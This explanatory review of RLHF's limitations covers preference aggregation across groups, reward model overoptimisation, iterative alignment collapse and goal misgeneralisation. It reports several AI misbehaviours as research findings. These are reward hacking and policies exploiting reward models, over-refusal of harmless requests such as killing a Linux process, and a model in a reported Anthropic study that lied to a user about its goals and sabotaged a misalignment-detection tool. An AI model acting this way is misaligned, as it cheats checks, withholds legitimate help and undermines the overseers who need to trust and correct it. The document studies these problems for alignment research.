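Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind. It replaces the score with a model that predicts which of any two answers people will prefer, and trains the policy until people would not prefer any other policy's answers to its own more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. But Liu and colleagues also show that if one answer beats all the others and the KL penalty is negligible, the only solution is to give that answer every time. In one of their examples, the winner beats the other three answers with only 53%, 52% and 51% of preferences. They expect such winners to be rare, but they base this on the same model of random evaluators.

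Another option is to predict each choice from the usual score difference plus a second term that can represent cycles, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their method did better than the plain Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, but the gain they highlight, with a small Gemma model from Google, was only 1.23%. Cycles may cause a small share of ordinary reward models' errors, at least on tests of that type.

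### What a minority loses

Two groups can disagree without any cycle. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that the choices of each group fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly but that the groups have different scores. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices fits a weighted average of their preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as how much worse off it is, judged by its own scores, with the shared policy than with one trained for that group alone. Their theorem has the form

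alignment gap ≥ K × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the evaluators, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the others, and K is a positive constant that grows as the KL penalty weakens. The proof also assumes that the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but much of the impossibility comes from having a single policy. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no one policy can be best for both, whatever reward the developers use. The theorem is more useful for showing that small groups with distinctive preferences stand to lose the most.

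The test used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, in varying proportions. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

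When its accuracy on the minority's preferences is below 50%, the reward model tends to score the answer the minority rejected higher than the one they chose. Most of the drop in accuracy had already happened when the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, so a group does not have to be tiny to lose its influence.

MaxMin-RLHF trains one reward model per group of evaluators. It assigns each evaluator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy at each step on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that comparisons alone cannot separate a mixture of reward functions, but MaxMin-RLHF also uses information about who made each choice.

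In one test, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 57.5% of the time when judging for one group and 60% when judging for the other. For a model trained with a single reward on an even mixture of users, the figures were 56% and 52%. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Each reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score in one group's model would make that group look permanently well served without changing any predictions. Before the method can favour the worst-off group, someone has to decide how to compare scores across groups, and this can't be determined from people's preference comparisons.

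### Does the trilemma prove that RLHF must fail?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping claim about these trade-offs in a workshop position paper, *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values, be affordable to train and withstand attacks or changed conditions. In their hypothetical example, a company recruits evaluators in San Francisco and Tokyo and gets inconsistent labels. It strengthens the KL penalty to cope with the noise, which erases the minority view it set out to include.

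The abstract announces a proof, but the paper contains definitions and an "Informal Trilemma Statement" with no theorem or proof after it. According to the statement, when the population and the range of possible attacks are large enough, no method whose cost grows only polynomially can be both highly representative and highly robust. Sahoo and colleagues also give a minimum cost proportional to

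2^d / (ε² n δ)

where d is the number of dimensions of context, ε the error in representing people and δ the chance of failure under attack. They do not derive it. If n is the size of the population, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the minimum cost falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what they argue.

Their definition of representativeness is also weaker than the word suggests. A policy π counts as representative if

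| average over people of V(π) − estimated average | ≤ ε

where V(π) is how much a person values the policy. The definition requires only that developers estimate the average accurately. A policy that served 90% of people well and ignored the rest would pass, provided that the estimate was right.

If V lies between 0 and 1, a random sample of fewer than 19,000 people is enough to estimate its average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation needs 10 to 100 million samples. The smaller figure applies to judging one finished policy from truthful ratings. Finding a good policy is harder, but Sahoo and colleagues don't show that it takes exponentially many operations.

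In their limitations section, they describe the bounds as "complexity sketches" based on worst cases and say they have not tested the framework empirically. Their estimate that current systems collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons is also out of date, since Nvidia's HelpSteer3 alone has more than 40,000. Nobody has proved this trilemma, though the trade-offs may be real, and the experiment with majority and minority users measures one of them.

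*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the same name for a more modest idea. Its three aims are that a method should improve the score it optimises, the score should represent the intended target, and the improvement should hold under new conditions. It presents these as an engineering checklist, "not as an impossibility result", and accepts that a method can improve all three in a particular setting.

### Whose norms reach everyone else?

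Pooling labels assumes they express the evaluators' own preferences. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt this, because paid evaluators have an incentive to give the ratings they think their employers want, and those employers are largely American or at least Western. If this is right, recruiting evaluators from more countries would add fewer perspectives than one might expect.

Casper and colleagues cite studies which found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF and that RLHF-trained models expressed a narrow range of political opinions. They say the cause of the bias is unclear, though they suspect OpenAI's practice of choosing labellers who agreed with its researchers.

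Optimisation can also narrow a model's opinions even when the labels are unbiased. Suppose that 55% of evaluators prefer one of two answers to a political question, and that the model initially gives each answer half the time. The fitted scores differ by 0.2. With β at 1, ideal RLHF would give the first answer 55% of the time, matching the evaluators. With β at 0.02, it would favour the first answer by more than 20,000 to one. Actual training stops well short of this, but it can still turn a slight majority into a nearly uniform answer.

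Newspapers also take editorial positions, but their readers can buy another paper, whereas Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues worry about what happens when the same few AI systems serve most of the world. They expect the values and language of dominant groups to spread by "seamless, non-coercive imposition", as the systems' output makes other values and ways of writing seem less worthy of interest. Smaller communities would have to choose between doing without a capable system and using one trained mainly on other people's data. This argument concerns what could happen, and the researchers do not measure how far users' own values or writing have changed.

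### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose one response, distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's choices. They tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some evaluators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets has no information about which criterion applied to a given pair.

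They then checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts. The cautious version in the last row scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
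| Trained on both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The tests covered only reward models, so they do not show how a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would behave.

Caution would not help the students who need the Pell Grant, though. When most users find information mildly annoying and a few find it vital, its scores vary widely, and the bottom 1% reflects the annoyed majority. A cautious reward model would favor leaving the information out, just as the ordinary one does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend using the range of scores to detect disagreement, which would let a developer decide what to do about it.

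Personalisation avoids averaging. Lambert and colleagues suggest letting users choose a model that matches their preferences, and point to early services that offer a menu of models, though they expect many technical difficulties. This would work well for matters of taste, such as length or formality. It would work less well where the problem is too much agreement with the user, since giving 14 assistants a short profile of the user made all of them more likely to wrongly agree. It also gives no weight to people outside the conversation, such as a neighbour the user wants help harassing.

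### Who chooses the rule?

Developers can use social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, to see what each way of combining preferences gives up. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B should not depend on what people think of C. The Borda count violated this condition in the example of the five evaluators above. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way around Arrow's result that relies on comparing how much different people gain or lose. Ordinary RLHF cannot use it because evaluators' comparisons leave out that information.

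*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that no training objective is neutral, because each is in effect a rule for making collective decisions. Bradley–Terry training favours answers that do well against many alternatives, Nash learning favours the answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, if one exists, and MaxMin-RLHF favours the group that is worst off. Companies that use the standard loss function have chosen the first rule, probably unintentionally.

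Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go further and call value alignment an impossible task "if seen from a purely technical point of view". Values differ between communities, and communities keep renegotiating them, so a reward model can at best record what some people thought at one time. They argue that technical proposals neglect the role of democratic institutions in settling such questions through law and policy. This is a strong objection to the claim that better training could resolve a conflict of values, but a weaker one to using RLHF to carry out a decision made in some other way. A legislature or a public consultation could choose the rule, and a reward model could then apply it.

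Even then, it would be hard to reach a decision for a chatbot that people use everywhere and for almost anything. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would rather build smaller models for limited purposes and local needs, which would require far fewer people to agree.

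## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect reward model?

Even if people settled their disagreements and one reward function could express the outcome, developers would still have to learn that function from a limited sample of judgements, then train a policy to find the answers that score highest under the learned version. This training moves the policy away from the answers that people judged and towards answers whose scores are least reliable. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

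### Many reward models fit the same comparisons

Feedback covers very few of the possible prompts (the ratio κ) and outputs (ρ), so Chaudhari and colleagues call reward fitting underdetermined. Many reward functions match every label, and almost all of them are wrong somewhere outside the labeled data.

Suppose that every answer in a dataset is between 50 and 300 words long, and that in every pair the longer answer has more useful content and is labelled as better. A reward model could score answers by their useful content, by their length, or by length up to 300 words with a penalty beyond that. All three would match every label, and a held-out test drawn from the same data could not distinguish them. But they would score 1,000-word answers differently, and the dataset has no labels for those. The function that training produces isn't random and often generalises well, or RLHF would not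 work, but the data alone don't ensure that it will.

To see what wrong scores cost, Chaudhari and colleagues compare a policy trained on the learned reward r with one trained on the true reward R*. They assume that r is perfect on every prompt with feedback, so the whole gap comes from other prompts. It grows with the sum, over those prompts and their possible answers, of

π₀(y | x) × | ( e^(R*(x, y)/β) − e^(r(x, y)/β) ) × R*(x, y) |

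This leaves out the rescaling that makes each policy's probabilities sum to one, so it is a better guide to which errors matter than to how much. An error matters more if the starting model is likely to write the answer. An overestimate also matters far more than an underestimate of the same size, because the scores are in an exponent.

### Why a low test error is not enough

Suppose the starting model answers a prompt well almost every time, but once in a million attempts it writes a fluent answer with a dangerous mistake. The good answers all have a true reward of 0, and the dangerous one has a true reward of −10. A reward model scores every good answer correctly but gives the dangerous one 0.4. Its average error over the starting model's answers is about 0.00001, and a test on 10,000 of them would miss the problem 99 times in 100.

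With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer by e^20, or about 485 million, so that answer makes up 99.8% of the output. The policy's regret, which is the gap between its true reward and the best available, is about 10, even though the reward model's test result was nearly perfect.

In general, if the average error on the test data is ε, the score of an answer that makes up a share p of that data can be wrong by as much as ε/p. A small enough average error guarantees low regret if every possible answer makes up at least some known share of the data. But for any fixed average error, a rare enough answer can be very bad and still score well. Language models can write so many different answers that most of them are very rare.

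Real training is less extreme than the ideal because it reinforces only answers the policy actually writes, and a one-in-a-million answer may never come up. But each update also makes answers similar to the high-scoring ones more likely, so rarer ones may gradually start to appear.

### A "gold" model in place of people

Finding the point at which further training does harm would require people to judge the policy's answers repeatedly, which would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The OpenAI team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000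 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how the true reward changed.

They optimised using both reinforcement learning with PPO, as in ordinary RLHF, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means harder optimisation.

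To compare runs, they measured how far the resulting output had moved from the starting model by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward, R, starts at 0 and follows two different curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The table adds a proxy score that rises by an invented 1.2 per unit of distance, since the real proxy scores came to rise roughly in a straight line:

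| Distance d | Answers to choose from, n | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 4.8 |

The true reward peaks at a distance of 2 and falls back to its starting value at 4, while the proxy score rises throughout. In real training, developers see only the proxy score, so they can't tell when they have passed the peak.

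Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held up when they tested it at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve bends much later. With the best-of-n constants it would peak at a distance of about 20, though the fitted constants differ between the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, because each update starts from the last one instead of from the original model. A given KL divergence is therefore not equally dangerous under every method. When optimisation is measured by proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike.

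Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves fell more slowly. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than guessing, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

### Why the true reward falls

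Gao and colleagues relate the curves to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the effect is plain bad luck in selection. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average true reward rises by only

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

for each extra point of score. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point above it. Selecting for the score is then half as useful as it looks, but it never does harm.

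A fall in true reward needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues expect that it happens mainly because the policy starts giving answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. They had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

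The gold model in this experiment stands in for human labels, so the curves show only how a proxy departs from those labels, a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledged. If the labels depart from what people intended, the true peak may come earlier than the experiment suggests. The models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned against extrapolating to models that could.

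### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and training as an attempt to pick a good draw using M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The gain over the starting model can't exceed

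σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two quantities, the policy has not moved far enough to use what the comparisons reveal. When the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons have nothing more to offer, and moving further only adds risk. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about a quarter.

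Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a larger version of the gold-model experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

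This changes what a developer might conclude from the earlier work. Collecting more comparisons delays overoptimisation but raises the peak only slowly. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so neither study shows how large the returns would be in a commercial system.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

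The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that increasing the penalty's strength, β, reduces the effect of wrong scores but also keeps the policy closer to the starting model, so it loses some of the benefit of correct scores.

The penalty is not clearly better than stopping training sooner. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably change the true reward. They cautioned that this result might depend on the settings of their training algorithm. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's movement even without an explicit penalty. Still, some earlier OpenAI policies trained without a penalty ended up writing nonsense.

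*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that under some conditions the penalty offers no protection. Whether it helps depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Larger errors quickly become almost impossible in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but become rare only slowly in a heavy-tailed one, like that of losses in financial markets.

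Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that wrote such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the starting model, would raise its average score by at least 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from that model. If it instead wrote answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts, it would still gain at least 10, but the KL divergence would fall to about 0.0003. Users would not benefit, because the gain is all error. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average error by at most 0.55, and one of 0.0003 by at most about 0.02.

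A KL penalty therefore can't rule out this strategy, because the strategy can incur almost no penalty. Training won't necessarily find it, though. Kwa and colleagues note that such policies are only one of many high-scoring families, and that when β is fixed, a policy may well move further and find better answers too.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for ordinary chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve. A search for strings of text with unusually high scores found nothing that would help a policy exploit the reward model. Using the best of those strings 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it could not exclude heavy tails. Developers can also cap the reward to remove the problem of extreme scores,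 but a cap is a mistake where extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a system that trades shares.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value rise without limit. The reward models they tested look light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, and they give an example of how such dependence can matter. The true value of answers follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for middling answers, those within 1 of the average, carry noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. As a developer raises the minimum score for keeping an answer, the answers kept are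 increasingly middling ones whose errors happened to raise their scores, and their average true value falls back to zero.

The KL penalty alone therefore doesn't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, but they don't know how to build one.

### Long answers, refusals and objective mismatch

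Overoptimisation in a released chatbot usually shows up as padding, hedging, repeated phrases and needless refusals, rather than the collapse at the bottom of the table. Lambert and Calandra trace these behaviours to reward models that give too high a score to phrases that don't benefit the user, such as safety warnings.

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. A developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, but the policy can still exploit other features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall under DPO, and reported that a length correction did not fix overoptimisation and might have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length. This fits the example of the three reward functions, since length is simpler to learn than usefulness.

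Safety tests can hide over-refusal. The Llama 2 model that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process had learned to refuse requests that sound dangerous, a pattern that usually earned approval. Such a model does very well on a safety test that contains only harmful requests, because every refusal counts as a success. To detect the problem, the developers would need a second test made of innocent requests that sound dangerous.

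Lambert and Calandra's "objective mismatch" covers both cases because the reward model, the policy and the final test results can each improve without the others. They think engineers can make the most progress on the connection between the reward model and the policy. Teams working with large models often weaken that connection by spending extra computing power to find a "stable" run, in which the reward climbs steadily. This selects for a high proxy score, and the policy in such a run may simply have learned a dependable way to exploit the reward model.

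The connection between reward models and final tests has received less study. A reward model that is easy to optimise may be a poor guide to what users want, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons gives little indication of how it will score answers the policy has yet to write. Lambert and Calandra consider the connection between the policy and the final tests the smallest source of mismatch but the easiest to monitor, because a team can plot test results against reward during training and see where they diverge.

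DPO combines the reward model and the policy in one network, which removes one possible source of mismatch, but Lambert and Calandra expect it to introduce others.

### Why answers become alike

RLHF also reduces the variety of a model's answers, and would do so even if every score were right. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't reward variety across answers.

Suppose a model knows 100 jokes and tells each of them 1% of the time. Their scores are spaced 0.01 apart, so the best joke scores barely higher than the next. With a β of 1, ideal RLHF would tell the best joke about 1.6% of the time. With a β of 0.02, it would tell that joke 39% of the time and one of the top five 92% of the time.

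Less varied output is sometimes an improvement. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, it should say "probably" every time, instead of saying yes nine times out of ten and no the tenth. But for stories, names or invented characters, users want variety. RLHF may also make a model worse at estimating its own reliability. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after this stage of training.

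Casper and colleagues class the loss of variety as tractable, and a higher β does preserve more variety, though quality then improves less. The loss also limits what developers can learn from collecting more human comparisons, because evaluators can judge only the kinds of output the policy still produces.

### When the policy supplies the reward model's data

Going back for more comparisons is the obvious remedy for overoptimisation. The developers have people compare the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and carry on. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should gain. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

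R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd to the true reward. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and it would probably fail if the rounds became too short. The extra rounds would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

The assumption about each new reward model is doubtful because the policy now determines what data the reward model receives. Suppose the first reward model underrates answers that begin with a clarifying question. The policy stops asking such questions, so the next set of comparisons contains none, and more labelling can't reveal the mistake. Overrated features, by contrast, fill the comparisons, but they often appear in both answers of a pair, where they don't affect the choice. Casper and colleagues consider these accumulating errors tractable, since developers can include answers from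 other sources.

A reward model trained alongside one policy may also work only for that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds and control tasks by using learned reward models to train new policies from scratch. They call the resulting failures "relearning failures". Good performance by the original policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has captured the intended behaviour.

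*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the repeated training of a policy and its reward model as a game. The policy moves first by generating data, and the reward model responds by fitting that data. A policy that accounted for this response would optimise its current score plus a term for each answer's effect on the reward model's future scores. PPO and similar algorithms leave out the second term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's current mistakes, that retraining on the results reinforces those mistakes, and that quality deteriorates over the rounds. They call this process "alignment collapse".

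Their remedy puts an approximation of the missing term back. In the simplest version, where people rate single answers, the corrected score is

r − γ (r − U) g

where U is the answer's true value, g is a measure of how strongly a training step on the answer would move its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them. Nobody knows U in practice, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last two states. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as still overrated.

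In a simulation with a known true reward, standard training first approached the best outcome and then drifted away from it, while the corrected method arrived and stayed. Gauthier and colleagues then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, using another small model in place of human evaluators. A third model compared the results on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness:

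| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with access to the evaluator's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction estimated from the reward model's changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

A company that can't ask an evaluator about every candidate answer could use only the second correction, and that correction's advantage is small. Beating standard training also does not establish that standard training had collapsed.

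The argument for collapse also has a gap. If the policy exploits a mistake in the reward model and people then label the results accurately, the new labels should correct the mistake, so something has to prevent the reward model from learning the correction. Gauthier and colleagues' tests suggest that the obstacle is the reward model's size. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and enlarging it could greatly improve standard training. In the language-model experiment, they retrained only the reward model's final layer, which restricts it in a similar way. Their proof also requires the reward model to have a single best fit, which large neural networks do not have.

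The quality of the labels also limits the correction, because retraining moves scores towards the evaluators' judgments. If evaluators approve of a persuasive falsehood, retraining raises its score, and the second version of the correction would reward the policy for writing more such falsehoods.

### Do guarantees or ensembles solve the problem?

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a more reassuring result in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. When a policy is trained on n prompts, its shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many prompts would make it about ten times smaller. Training by small steps adds a term to this shortfall that shrinks more slowly. With the usual method, which estimates each step from a sample of the data, halving that term could take 256 times as many steps.

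Li and colleagues ask whether a policy trained on some prompts will also do well on others, which is a different question from the one Chaudhari and colleagues asked. They assume that the true reward is available for every answer during training, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that the training prompts come to cover those features as n grows. Under these assumptions, the danger described by κ is mild. The result is evidence that the reinforcement-learning step can generalise, which makes the quality of the reward model more important.

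Reward ensembles deal with the reward model directly. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starting points, and score each answer cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest score. The models should agree on familiar answers but may diverge on unfamiliar ones, because the data do not determine those scores. The cautious rule then removes the incentive to produce such answers. If three models give a strange answer 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, it counts as −0.6. In the dangerous-answer example, one sound reward model among several would be enough to stop the policy from giving that answer.

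The protection an ensemble gives depends on its reward models making different mistakes. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, every model may learn to reward length, and even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and Lambert and Calandra describe the improvement as partial. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

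## Can a model go wrong even when its rewards were correct?

Even if a reward model scored every training answer correctly, leaving the policy no errors to exploit, Casper and colleagues argue that two fundamental problems would remain: a policy can still behave badly in situations unlike its training, and optimal agents tend to seek power. The evidence for bad behaviour after correct training is much stronger than the evidence for power-seeking.

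### A coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, to train a neural network to play the video game CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Only the coin earns points, so the reward matched exactly what the designers wanted. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

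The goals "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour either. The network learned the one that seems to have been easier to learn.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike a policy that hacks its reward, the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own training reward once the coin moved. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only when a model can still do the intended task in the new situation but behaves as though it were pursuing something else. This differs from simple incompetence, and the difference matters because an agent that keeps its skills can do a great deal of harm, while a confused one that gets stuck in a corner usually does little. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not assume that the model represents a goal internally.

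Another test suggests that it can be hard to work out which goal a network has learned. PPO also trains a "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's values suggested it would stay beside the wall.

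### How much variety is enough?

Training on more varied situations can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The approach was less effective in a maze game from the same study, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that the researchers placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though location alone no longer led it to the cheese.

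Standard training can leave a model with the wrong goal because it maximises average reward. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has its coin somewhere unusual. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the largest regret over all levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 10 in the unusual level, however rare that level is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the largest regret. In its experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust than standard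 training, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest regret.

A game designer can list the places where a coin might be, but nobody can do the same for the situations a chatbot will meet. The largest regret is calculated only over the listed situations, so a missing one has no effect on it.

Outside games, it can also be hard to tell whether the rewards were correct. Shah and colleagues discuss an InstructGPT answer that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have seen few harmful requests in training, so that "give an informative answer" earned the same reward as "give an informative answer unless the request is harmful". But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, which would mean the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers had disagreed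 about these requests. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also say they designed many of their clearer examples to fail, so those examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### Well behaved in chat, misaligned in code

A November 2025 Anthropic study, which is closer to current practice, examined what else changes in a model that has learned to cheat on its training tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model's misbehaviour spread well beyond cheating. In one example of its internal reasoning, it planned to give a user a false, harmless-sounding account of its goal. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

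The original cheating is a case of faulty rewards, so the attempted repair is more relevant to this question. Anthropic applied standard RLHF, which only partly worked. The model appeared aligned in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. The Decoder notes that this pattern is especially hard to spot because the model behaves normally in everyday use.

The result has the same structure as CoinRun. If all the feedback comes from conversations, "behave well" and "behave well in conversation" earn the same reward. Scoring those conversations better would not separate the two, but feedback on programming tasks might. That feedback is harder to collect because evaluators would have to judge long programs and logs of a kind people often misjudge. The study does not show how often commercial models end up in this state, because it concerns a model that had already learned to cheat.

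### Does training remove abilities or only redistribute them?

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) explains such failures by arguing that reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model is to use abilities it already has. On this view, safety training makes refusals more likely, but the model can still write harmful text, and an unfamiliar prompt may lead it to do so.

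Ideal RLHF partly supports the view that training redistributes a model's abilities rather than removing them. It reweights each answer by e^(r/β), which is never zero, so any answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. But with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a score half a point lower cuts an answer's odds by a factor of about 72 billion. If that reduction held for every prompt, redistributing an ability would be almost the same as removing it. However, it may not hold for prompts unlike those in training.

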